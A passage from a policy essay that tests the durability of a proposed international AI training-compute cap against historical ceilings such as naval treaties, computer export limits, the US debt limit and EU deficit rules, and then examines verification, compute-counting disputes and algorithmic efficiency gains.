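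Britain already had equality with the strongest navy, and the treaties kept Japan at three fifths of Britain's strength in battleships. Japan, however, had to accept a permanent American advantage in return for the treaties' benefits.

The inequality also explains why Japan demanded both ships and the right to decide its own naval strength. The ambassador in Washington spoke of prestige, and the captain who visited in July suggested that Japan might be satisfied with its existing total tonnage if others conceded that right. But prestige was not Japan's only motive, because it rejected the British offer of equal status with a smaller fleet.

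Political change best explains why Japan refused unequal naval limits in 1934 after ratifying them in 1930. The inequality can't explain the timing, because Japan's quotas hadn't changed. By 1934, Japan had lost the civilian control that had allowed Hamaguchi to overrule the navy, its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its government had announced that it was leaving the League of Nations.

But the treaties had also shaped Japan's politics. The fight over ratification in 1930 united the navy's hardliners with the nationalist right, and the ratio gave them a grievance that any voter could understand. American shipbuilding then let them argue that the ratio was dangerous as well as insulting. If the United States had kept leaving its quota unused, a moderate Japanese government would have had a better case for staying in the treaties, but by 1934 such a government might no longer have been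 able to act on that case.

Hall concludes more broadly that a system of arms limits is vulnerable if it doesn't cover every important region and type of weapon. Germany was not a party to the treaties, and its rearmament was one reason Britain wanted more ships. Hall's lesson explains the strain on the treaties well, but not Japan's departure, because the Japanese navy measured itself almost entirely against the American one.

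We can't tell from a single case how much each cause contributed. The limits on Japan's smaller ships began to constrain it in the same four years that its politics changed, and the ratio was unequal throughout. Nobody knows whether the officers who ran the navy in 1934 would have kept to an equal limit once they had reached it, or whether a cabinet like Hamaguchi's would have accepted the sloping line. The expiry date also complicates the case, because it forced a decision when the hardliners were strongest. If the London limits had continued by default, Japan could still have left the Washington treaty, but it couldn't have escaped the limits on its smaller ships just by refusing to sign new ones.

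### An equal number and unequal effects

A compute cap is closer to the common upper limit Japan proposed than to the ratios it rejected. Every country would be allowed the same amount of training compute, so no government would have to tell its public that it had accepted a lower limit than a rival's. That would remove the grievance Japanese nationalists used most effectively.

But the United States and Britain rejected the common upper limit because they thought it would be unfair to them. Each had to defend possessions in more than one ocean, whereas Japan could keep its fleet close to home. Equal navies would have made Japan the strongest power in East Asia. An equal limit can favour one side when the countries' circumstances differ.

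In AI, it isn't obvious which side that would be, because each could correctly complain that the cap favors the other. A country behind in training compute could lawfully catch up until both were training at the cap, so the leader might see the cap as a way to take away its advantage. But the leader might also have better training methods, which would give it a more capable model from the same number of FLOP, and more chips on which to run copies of that model. The cap would leave those advantages in place, so the other country might see it as a way to keep the leader in front.

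The history of American under-building suggests that such complaints could arise without any change to the cap. Suppose two countries have the same cap, but one has ten times as many chips. The difference may cause little alarm as long as that country uses most of its chips for other things. If it then began training ten models at once, each at the cap, it would still be obeying the treaty, as Roosevelt was when he ordered his cruisers. But the other country might conclude that the agreement no longer gave it what it had expected.

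In one respect, the naval treaties had a better start than a high cap would have. Their parties gave up ships at the beginning, which showed they were willing to make sacrifices for the agreement.

The two-year notice period gave the other parties less protection than its length might suggest, because Japan could prepare while the treaties were still in force. Japanese designers began work on the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, before their government had given notice, and the navy started building the ship ten months after the treaties ended. A government that planned to leave a compute cap could likewise use a notice period to buy chips and build power stations, so that it could begin a larger training run soon after the cap ceased to apply.

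## Ceilings that were raised when they began to bind

Japan left the naval treaties when the other powers refused to change its share. Governments can also escape a limit without withdrawing, if those who control it are willing to raise it, postpone it or stop enforcing it. Governments have done this with American limits on the speed of exported computers, the US federal debt limit, Congress's 2011 spending caps, the European Union's rule on budget deficits, and a treaty's limits on weapons at the edges of Europe. The computer limits are the most similar to a compute cap, because they fixed an amount of computing in a fast-growing field.

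### The speed of exported computers

The United States requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, which could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s, the requirement applied to computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how that threshold rose for buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

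| Announced | Licence needed above, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Licence needed above, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it would rise as much in a little over four years.

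This was a milder restriction than a cap, because a company could apply to sell a faster machine. In fiscal year 2001, the government approved 32 such applications and refused one, according to the Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002). But applying took time, and exporters had needed 395 licences in fiscal year 1995, so the limit was binding by then. After the government next raised the limit, the number of licences fell to 42 in 1997.

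The president could raise the limit without a vote in Congress. Congress tried to slow this down in November 1997, after 17 American computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The new law required the president to report on whether foreign companies already sold computers as fast as the new limit would allow, their military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. Part of each increase also had to wait six months, a delay Congress later cut to 60 days. Five of the seven increases between 1993 and 2002 came after this law.

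The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the president's reasons and repeatedly found them inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) deals with the increase that took effect in January 1996. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study's conclusion that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and on its prediction that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be too by 1997. GAO found no evidence or analysis to support these claims. It also found that countries such as China couldn't readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign companies without restrictions. Nobody assessed what those countries might do with faster computers until two and a half years after the increase, when the Energy Department concluded that China's nuclear weapons programme had the most to gain.

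By 2000, officials were basing the limit on what manufacturers planned to sell. They expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they chose 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), which wrote the rules, attributed the change to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) points out that the president's report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers up to that speed. GAO also called the control system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS.

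The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group. Its representatives told defence officials that 32-processor machines would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the limit wasn't raised. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would make such machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors asked the companies, only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to, because they saw no market for such powerful servers and no software to run on them.

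The government raised this limit before most of the machines meant to justify the increase existed. AI developers could likewise ask for a higher cap based on a forecast, well before any training run reached the old one.

Some increase was unavoidable, though. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1992 limit had stayed in force, a company would have needed a licence to sell an office computer in Shanghai. But the slower machines had not become harmless. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and such a computer was as useful for designing aircraft in 2002 as before, but much easier to buy.

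This argument would be weaker against a compute cap, because it will be a long time before anyone can do a training run of 10^27 FLOP on office equipment. Governments that wanted a higher cap in the next few years would need a different reason.

The United States tried to coordinate its limits with other exporting countries, but didn't always wait for them. In 1993, it unilaterally raised the limit set in an agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. In 2002, the United States raised its limit again without the consent of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder, but the other members adopted the same limit within the year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Once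 the largest producer had raised its limit, its partners had little to gain from holding their own companies to the old one.

Congress kept a limit in place but did not stop the government from raising it. In January 2001, President Clinton said he would like to end the controls on high-performance computers, but the 1997 law required them. Two years later, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops, and kept raising the limit. It was 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2008, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017) list an increase from 12.5 to 16.

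The control level hardly changed for Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. It was still 6 MTOPS in 2001, when China's reached 85,000. American companies presumably had few sales to lose there, and officials wanted to deny those countries computers of almost any speed.

### The federal debt limit

The debt limit is the most the US government may legally owe. When borrowing reaches it, only a new law can raise or suspend it. The Congressional Research Service counts 104 changes since the end of the Second World War. The Treasury Department's *Debt Limit* counts 78 since 1960, 49 under Republican presidents and 29 under Democrats. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee (2025) gave the same figure of 78 in April 2025, so the increase that July brings it to 79.

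The US federal debt limit returned on 2 January 2025, after a suspension expired. It was set at $36.1 trillion, exactly what the government then owed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Policy Questions* (2025), so it was binding from its first day. The Treasury used accounting measures to keep paying its bills, and warned in May that these would probably run out in August. The House passed an increase of $4 trillion by 215 votes to 214, the Senate made it $5 trillion, and President Trump signed the law on 4 July, bringing the limit to $41.1 trillion. Projections made after the increase showed borrowing approaching the new limit in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

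Congress often suspends the debt limit instead of choosing a new number, and has done so eight times since 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). During a suspension, the government borrows what existing laws require. When the suspension ends, the limit is reset to the amount the government then owes.

The limit has this record because it applies to bills Congress has already agreed to pay. If Congress refused to raise it, the government would default, and the Treasury expects a financial crisis would follow. A legislator who wants less borrowing can't sensibly get it by refusing to raise the limit. Threatening to refuse is useful mainly for extracting other concessions, but the Treasury's advisers say worries about the limit have raised the government's borrowing costs and contributed to downgrades of its credit rating.

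Refusing to raise a compute cap would be less drastic than refusing to raise the debt limit. Existing models would keep running, and developers would go without an improvement they had hoped for. The two cases are more alike if companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, because their ability to repay might then depend on the next increase in the cap.

### The spending caps of 2011

In 2011, members of Congress used the threat of default to extract spending limits. The Budget Control Act, signed that August, allowed the debt limit to rise by $2.1 trillion in stages, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*. In return, it capped discretionary spending, the part of federal spending that Congress votes on each year, through fiscal year 2021.

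The act also created a bipartisan committee to find further savings. If the committee failed, lower caps would take effect automatically, with the cuts split equally between defence and other programmes. Each party would lose something it valued, and the drafters hoped this would force a deal. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013.

Any later Congress could change the caps by passing a law, and four laws did so between 2013 and 2019, each covering two years. The first two raised them modestly. For 2014, the original cap was $1,066 billion, the automatic cuts lowered it to $967 billion, and Congress settled on $1,012 billion. By 2018, Congress was exceeding the original caps. The original cap for that year was $1,156 billion and the automatic cuts would have made it $1,065 billion, but Congress allowed $1,208 billion. The automatic cuts were meant to hold the caps in place,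 but they gave both parties a reason to raise them. Republicans wanted more for defence and Democrats wanted more for other programmes, so both gained by raising the two halves together.

The caps did have an effect. Discretionary spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to about $1.18 trillion in 2014, though lower war costs and the end of a stimulus programme account for some of that. Congress also used caps again after the old ones expired. Another debt limit dispute, in 2023, ended with the limit suspended and new spending caps in law through fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Debt and the Debt Limit in 2025*.

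### The 3 percent rule in Europe

Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of gross domestic product. Germany wanted this limit enforced and pressed for the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which provides for fines on countries that use the euro. In 2002, Germany and France both exceeded the limit.

By November 2003, neither France nor Germany had done enough to satisfy the European Commission, the EU's executive. It asked the finance ministers to give both countries formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before fines. This required two thirds of the weighted votes of the other euro countries. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The proposals failed on 25 November, and the ministers put both procedures on hold. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in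 July 2004, but it accepted that the ministers didn't have to adopt the Commission's recommendations, so both countries still avoided formal notice.

Governments have revised the pact several times since, in both directions:

- In 2005, they gave countries longer to correct a deficit and widened the list of excuses.
- In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, they made penalties harder to block. A fine proposed by the Commission would now stand unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it.
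- In 2020, they activated a general escape clause because of the pandemic, and kept it in use until the end of 2023.
- In 2024, they adopted rules built around a multi-year spending path for each country.
- In 2025, they let countries exceed their paths for extra defence spending of up to 1.5 percent of gross domestic product.

The 3 percent deficit limit has stayed the same throughout. Replacing it takes a unanimous vote of the member states, while under the original pact a minority with slightly more than a third of the votes could stop enforcement. Governments that wanted relief therefore sought it through weaker enforcement rather than a higher limit. The tougher voting procedure of 2011 hasn't changed the outcome much. When Spain and Portugal faced fines in 2016, the Commission itself proposed setting them at zero, and by the end of 2025 no country had paid a fine for running too large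 a deficit.

Making a compute cap hard to amend protects only the number, not its enforcement. If raising the cap required a long ratification, the two governments that signed it might well leave the number alone and stop responding when a training run exceeded it.

### Weapons on the flanks of Europe

Only one of the five cases, the limits on weapons in Europe, comes from a treaty between military rivals. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 by NATO and Warsaw Pact members, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set separate, tighter limits for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the area, so that Soviet forces withdrawn from central Europe couldn't gather on the borders of Norway or Turkey.

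The Soviet Union broke up the next year, and its successors divided its allowance. Russia could keep 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces on the flanks, which included the North Caucasus. In 1993, Russia began asking for relief from these limits, arguing that the North Caucasus was now its most dangerous border. It went to war in Chechnya, inside the flank zone, in December 1994. When the limits took full effect in November 1995, Russia exceeded them.

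Six months later, all 30 parties agreed to a revision. They kept the numerical limits for the flanks but moved several Russian regions out of the zone, and they gave Russia until May 1999 to comply. In the old, larger zone, Russia could then have 1,800 tanks and 3,700 armoured combat vehicles, well over twice as many armoured combat vehicles as before.

Every party had a veto, including Norway, Turkey and the former Soviet republics that bordered the zone, and some of them objected to the change. They agreed because the realistic alternative was that Russia would stay in open breach or leave the treaty, and its neighbours would lose the inspections and the limits on Russian forces elsewhere. A country behind in AI could find itself in the same position if the leading country demanded a higher cap.

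The parties signed a broader revision in 1999, which would have raised the flank limit on armoured vehicles again. NATO governments declined to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, complaining about this delay, the enlargement of NATO and the flank limits themselves. It formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

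### What the cases have in common

| Ceiling | Number | When it began to bind | Who could raise it | If nobody acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | 195 MTOPS in 1992 | by fiscal year 1995, with 395 licences needed | the president, reporting to Congress from 1997 | ordinary machines would need licences | 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, with more increases on a new scale |
| US debt limit | $36.1 trillion in 2025 | 2 January 2025 | Congress, by law | default, probably from August | raised to $41.1 trillion in July 2025 |
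| US spending caps | $1,066 billion for 2014, cut to $967 billion | March 2013, when automatic cuts began | Congress, by law | across-the-board cuts | raised for every year from 2014 to 2021 |
| EU deficit rule | 3 percent of gross domestic product | 2002, for Germany and France | all members for the number; enforcement needed two thirds of votes | no fine without a vote | number unchanged, enforcement suspended in 2003 and rules revised since |
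| Flank limits | 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces for Russia | November 1995 | all 30 parties | Russia stays in breach | zone redrawn in 1996, suspended by Russia in 2007, abandoned in 2023 |

Three conditions explain why the two American budget ceilings were raised very well: doing nothing was painful, a majority could raise the limit, and an increase hurt nobody immediately. A default or indiscriminate cuts would have hurt almost everyone, an ordinary law was enough to prevent either, and the people who might pay for the extra debt would do so much later. The same conditions do not explain all five outcomes.

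The other cases fit less well. Computer exporters faced lost sales and paperwork, which fell well short of a disaster, and the president could raise the limit without a majority. In the EU, inaction suited the countries over the limit because penalties required a vote. Changing the flank limits required every party's consent, and Russia's neighbours had reason to feel less safe as soon as the map changed.

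In these cases, those who wanted relief either helped make the decision or had strong influence over those who made it. The computer industry sat on the committees that advised the Commerce Department. The congressional committees that wanted more to spend could write it into the next budget law. France and Germany could vote on each other's cases, and Russia could walk out. Those who benefited from the limit were in a weaker position, either because the benefit was distant or because they stood to lose more from a breakdown than from a concession.

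A compute cap between the United States and China would share part of this pattern. AI companies would have their governments' attention, and the cap's benefit would be hard to point to because it would be a disaster that didn't happen. But raising the cap could quickly and visibly hurt the country that was behind, if the other had the chips to use the increase first. None of the three American ceilings had an opponent with such a clear reason to refuse an increase. The flank limits did have such an opponent, but the parties still revised them.

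### Raised, but by how much

A ceiling that has been raised can have no effect, or it can still prevent much of what people want to do. The US debt limit is the clearest example of a ceiling with no direct effect. Congress decides how much to borrow when it votes on taxes and spending, then adjusts the limit to fit. The limit has restrained borrowing only indirectly, through bargains such as the spending caps of 2011 and 2023.

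By 2002, the limit on computer exports to China and Russia restricted very little. Officials aimed to keep it just above the performance of machines that buyers could get elsewhere, so it was never meant to slow the spread of ordinary computers. It still covered the fastest computers, which few companies made.

The other three ceilings remained more effective. The first two increases in the spending caps reversed only about half of the automatic cuts. Germany and France did bring their deficits under 3 percent, helped by economic growth, and the ministers closed both cases in 2007. Russia exceeded the flank limits again during its second war in Chechnya, but by 2002 it was back within the levels of the 1999 revision, and foreign inspectors could keep visiting until 2007.

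The size of any increase in a compute cap would matter as much as whether the cap was raised at all. Suppose developers want to train at exactly the cap this year, and the compute they want grows fivefold a year. If governments double the cap every year, after three years it will be eight times as high, but developers will want 125 times as much compute. The cap would then hold them to about a sixteenth of what they wanted, despite three increases. If governments raised the cap fivefold each year, it would have no effect.

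The computer limit did roughly the second of these, because its rule of thumb was to stay just above what the market offered. If the parties to a compute cap adopted a similar rule and raised the cap whenever developers were ready for a larger run, the treaty and its inspectorate could remain in place without the cap ever preventing a training run.

### How far these cases support a forecast

This section includes these five ceilings because governments raised or loosened them, so they can't show how often that happens. Even if only one binding ceiling in ten were ever raised, five examples would be easy to find. Governments have also tightened some ceilings, even in the same field. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

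We can learn a good deal about the debt limit from its 104 changes, but little about ceilings in general, because one arrangement produced the same result each time. The spending caps aren't independent evidence either, since they came out of a debt limit dispute.

Three of the five were also American domestic rules. These are easier to raise than a cap between rivals would be, because a government can change its own rules without asking anyone or worrying that a rival will take advantage of the change. They are also harder to escape in other ways, because Congress has no treaty to withdraw from.

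The cases are more useful as evidence of how an increase would happen. The computer limits give good reason to expect that companies will ask for an increase early and cite foreign competition, and that officials will accept the claim without much checking. They also suggest that requiring a justification for each increase won't achieve much by itself, since presidents gave Congress inadequate reports and raised the limit anyway. I put less weight on them as a guide to timing, because the computer limit was raised to keep up with machines that anyone could soon buy.

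The flank limits are really the only case that shows whether two rivals would agree to raise a cap. The party that found the limit too tight got it loosened within seven months of the deadline, despite its neighbours' unease, and then stayed in the treaty for another eleven years.

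## Whether training could stay under the cap on paper and pass it in practice

Governments openly loosened the five ceilings in the previous section, by passing a law, redrawing a map or suspending a penalty. A compute cap could also stop restraining anyone while its text and number stayed the same. A government or company might train above it in secret. The parties might read the rules for counting compute so generously that larger runs fit under the cap. Or developers might obey the cap and use better methods to build the models it was meant to prevent. Secret training would break the treaty and generous counting might, but better methods would not, so inspectors wouldn't report them.

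### Three decades of false whaling figures

The best-known case of a long, secret breach comes from whaling. Under a 1946 treaty, the International Whaling Commission set catch limits and protected some species completely. The treaty required inspectors on every factory ship, but the inspectors worked for the ship's own government, and each government reported its own catch.

Soviet fleets broke whaling rules from 1948 until the late 1970s while their government sent the International Whaling Commission false figures. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later estimated that these fleets killed about 534,000 whales and that the reports left out about 179,000, or a third. The gap was widest for some of the most endangered species. In the southern hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but killed more than 48,000.

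In the 1950s, the whaling countries began to discuss putting observers on each other's ships, but they didn't do so until 1972. Illegal catches then fell sharply, although some false reporting continued. By then, the fleets had already killed most of the southern humpbacks.

In 1993, after the Soviet Union broke up, Alexey Yablokov, an environmental adviser to President Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Texas that the official Soviet catch figures were false. Soviet biologists who had sailed with the fleets had kept some of the real records and helped to reconstruct the catches.

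The whaling commission survived all this. Its scientists used the false figures to estimate how many whales were left, and the Soviet Union remained a member. The case also weakens an earlier argument for the cap, that a developer would have to involve many employees in breaking the law. Whole crews knew about the illegal whaling, and the secret still lasted for decades. But they lived in a state that punished disclosure, and they worked on an ocean where hardly anyone could watch them.

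### What inspectors could find

A large training run is easier to find than an illegal whaling voyage, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for months. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellites can detect relies on a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one analysis, and it used public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

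*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because so few factories can make the chips. That would work well for new chips, but many existing ones are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. To locate more than 99.9 percent of chips, as Krueger claims they could, governments would therefore have to do far better than public researchers have.

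Smuggling is one reason for the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If all 660,000 were in one place, they could perform 10^27 operations in less than three weeks. They are presumably spread among many owners, and China might declare them if it joined a treaty, but the United States would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

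Inspectors know where the chips in declared data centres are, but they have to establish what those chips are doing. One method is "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips have done, inspectors check samples of it, and both sides work out whether enough unexplained time remains for an illegal run. This gets harder as data centres grow, because an illegal run takes less time. A site with a million chips as fast as an H100 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days, or 3 percent of a year, so inspectors would need to account for about 97 percent of the site's work that year to rule out a breach.

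*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying that known chips aren't doing a large training run "appears difficult". Inspectors could check a declared job by running part of it again, for example, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Power consumption is probably an unreliable guide to what chips are doing when a state is trying to mislead inspectors. Most of the proposed techniques would need years of research before inspectors could use them.

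Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites and think hidden ones are the weak point. They assume that inspectors have permanent physical access to the chips and can have the power cut off if doubts remain. Both measures would probably work, but Koopmanschap and Barten set aside whether governments would accept them. A country that earned a lot from its data centres would be reluctant to switch them off just because a rival had doubts.

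Simpler measures could start sooner. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, and according to the review of verification methods, interviews and whistleblower protection should be effective. The whaling case is stronger evidence for using foreign inspectors than for relying on whistleblowers, because the biologists' records became public only after the government that had kept them secret was gone.

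A small hidden site would need years to exceed a high cap, so governments could be fairly confident that nobody was breaking it that way. They could be less confident that nobody was using a large hidden site, and least confident that nobody was falsely declaring the training done at a very large known site.

### Which computation counts

Two governments can have complete records of how a model was trained and still disagree about the size of the training run. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10^26 to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10^26 to teach it to reason. The total is a fifth over the cap, but each stage is under it, so the training is legal if the treaty treats the stages as separate runs.

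Scher and colleagues try to prevent such disputes in their draft treaty. They define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty, which is a tenth of the limit for new models. To deal with different number formats, they count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

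Even a carefully drafted cap leaves room for argument about which compute counts. During reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go to generating the model's attempts and only the rest to adjusting its parameters. A government whose developers were close to the cap would prefer to count only the adjustments. If its rival's developers were also close, both governments might accept that reading, and the cap would in effect rise without an amendment or a vote in the US Senate. If only one government would gain, the other would probably call training under that reading a breach.

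Under the draft treaty, computation that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting a finished model, does not count toward the cap. But models can often give better answers when they compute for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much compute to train a model reduces the compute needed to run it by about a factor of ten. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute it wanted could compensate by using roughly three to ten times as much compute each time the model is run. That would be expensive for ordinary customers, but a government might pay for it for a few important tasks.

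A treaty could limit this kind of computation too, but inspectors would have to watch how people use AI as well as how developers train it. A cap that left it out would be easier to enforce but would cover less of what makes a model capable.

### Better methods under the same number

Developers can also make progress without any dispute or deception. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys, rises as researchers find better training methods and better data. If it rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a cap of C can do what would have taken

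C × g^t

when the treaty was signed. At 3 times a year, a fixed cap allows after two years what once took 9 times as much compute. At 6 times a year, it allows what once took 36 times as much.

Suppose governments set the cap at 10^27 FLOP because they feared models that would take 10^28 FLOP to train with the methods available at the time. The last column of the table shows how long the cap would delay such a model once frontier training had reached the cap.

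| Efficiency gain per year | After two years, a run at the cap matches an older run of | Time until a run at the cap matches an older run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times the cap | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 9 times the cap | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 36 times the cap | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 100 times the cap | 1 year |
| 50 times | 2,500 times the cap | 7 months |

The cap still slows progress. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, together they multiply what developers can do by 15 a year, or tenfold about every ten months. Under a binding cap, only the efficiency gains remain, and the next tenfold gain takes 25 months. A fixed cap would therefore give a government some time to prepare for a particular kind of model, but would not permanently prevent that model from being built.

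### How fast methods improve

Researchers disagree widely about the speed. The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year and also cites a 2024 study, apparently the same one, so the two figures probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

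Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about 9 times a year among the models with the best methods, with a range of 3 to 40. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is about 10, and he gives 80 percent odds that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

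The highest figures are a poor guide to progress under a cap because they measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Catching up is easier, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and needed 3 percent of the compute. If everyone obeyed the cap, nobody would train models above it for smaller ones to learn from. Under Aguirre's counting rules, the larger model's compute would count toward the smaller model's total anyway.

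Some of the measured gains may also depend on compute continuing to grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with an older design and finds that the modern models' advantage increases with the size of the training run. For very small runs, the gains over ten years might be only about 20-fold, whereas an earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold. On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions came from using a few existing designs in larger runs, and those gains would stop if runs stopped growing.

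*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms get. It also points out that researchers facing a long-term limit might work on getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

Progress may not stagnate under a cap. Ho notes that the experiments behind the scale argument used at most 10^18 FLOP, and that the results for 10^23 FLOP, itself ten thousand times below a cap of 10^27, are extrapolated. He also notes that models improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. METR's recent study of Anthropic, whose progress had roughly doubled in speed, provides similar evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth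 in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic was not working under a cap, so its researchers could still test their ideas in larger and larger runs.

For a binding cap, a gain of 2 to 10 times a year seems a reasonable working range. The evidence doesn't rule out slower gains, particularly after the first few years.

### How much compute new methods need

A cap might slow the search for better methods if researchers needed huge training runs to find them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 36 innovations used in pretraining them, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it, then checked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various limits.

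Even a limit as strict as the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, would have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculations and researchers didn't have to train a model to check them. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP is 25 million times as high.

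The study's omissions make innovation seem to need less compute than it does. Published papers seldom mention failed experiments, and later researchers often spent much more compute confirming that an idea worked in large models. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish most of their methods, and the study's list covers only pretraining. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so some of the innovations that exceeded a limit might still have appeared under it.

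None of this changes the result for a high cap. If developing the transformer had actually taken a thousand times the compute reported in the paper, it would still have taken far less than 10^27 FLOP. Among experiments that used a significant amount of compute, the amount is growing about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. If that growth continued, a typical innovation would not need 10^27 FLOP until about 2035.

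But Barnett counted innovations without measuring the value of each. The transformer took little compute to invent, and most of its value appeared when developers trained it with far more. A high cap would hardly stop researchers from finding the next such design, although it could limit how much developers gained from that design.

### What this does to the pressure for a higher cap

Better methods relieve some of the pressure to raise the cap, since companies can keep selling improved models under it. They also make cheating less attractive. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a government that secretly trains with ten times the permitted compute gets a model that rivals obeying the cap can match 2.1 years later. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, they can match it after one year. The threat of a renewed race deters a violator more effectively when its head start is shorter.

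A rival can match the secret model sooner because the weakened cap does less to keep anyone from building such models. A cap could therefore survive for many years, with every declared run below 10^27 FLOP and every inspection honest, and still fail to prevent the models its drafters feared.

The parties could lower the cap each year. To allow no more capability than at the start, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years of threefold annual gains. Each reduction would ban training runs that had been legal the year before, so the political conflict that a high cap postpones would return every year. A limit on perplexity would avoid the annual change but has other problems.

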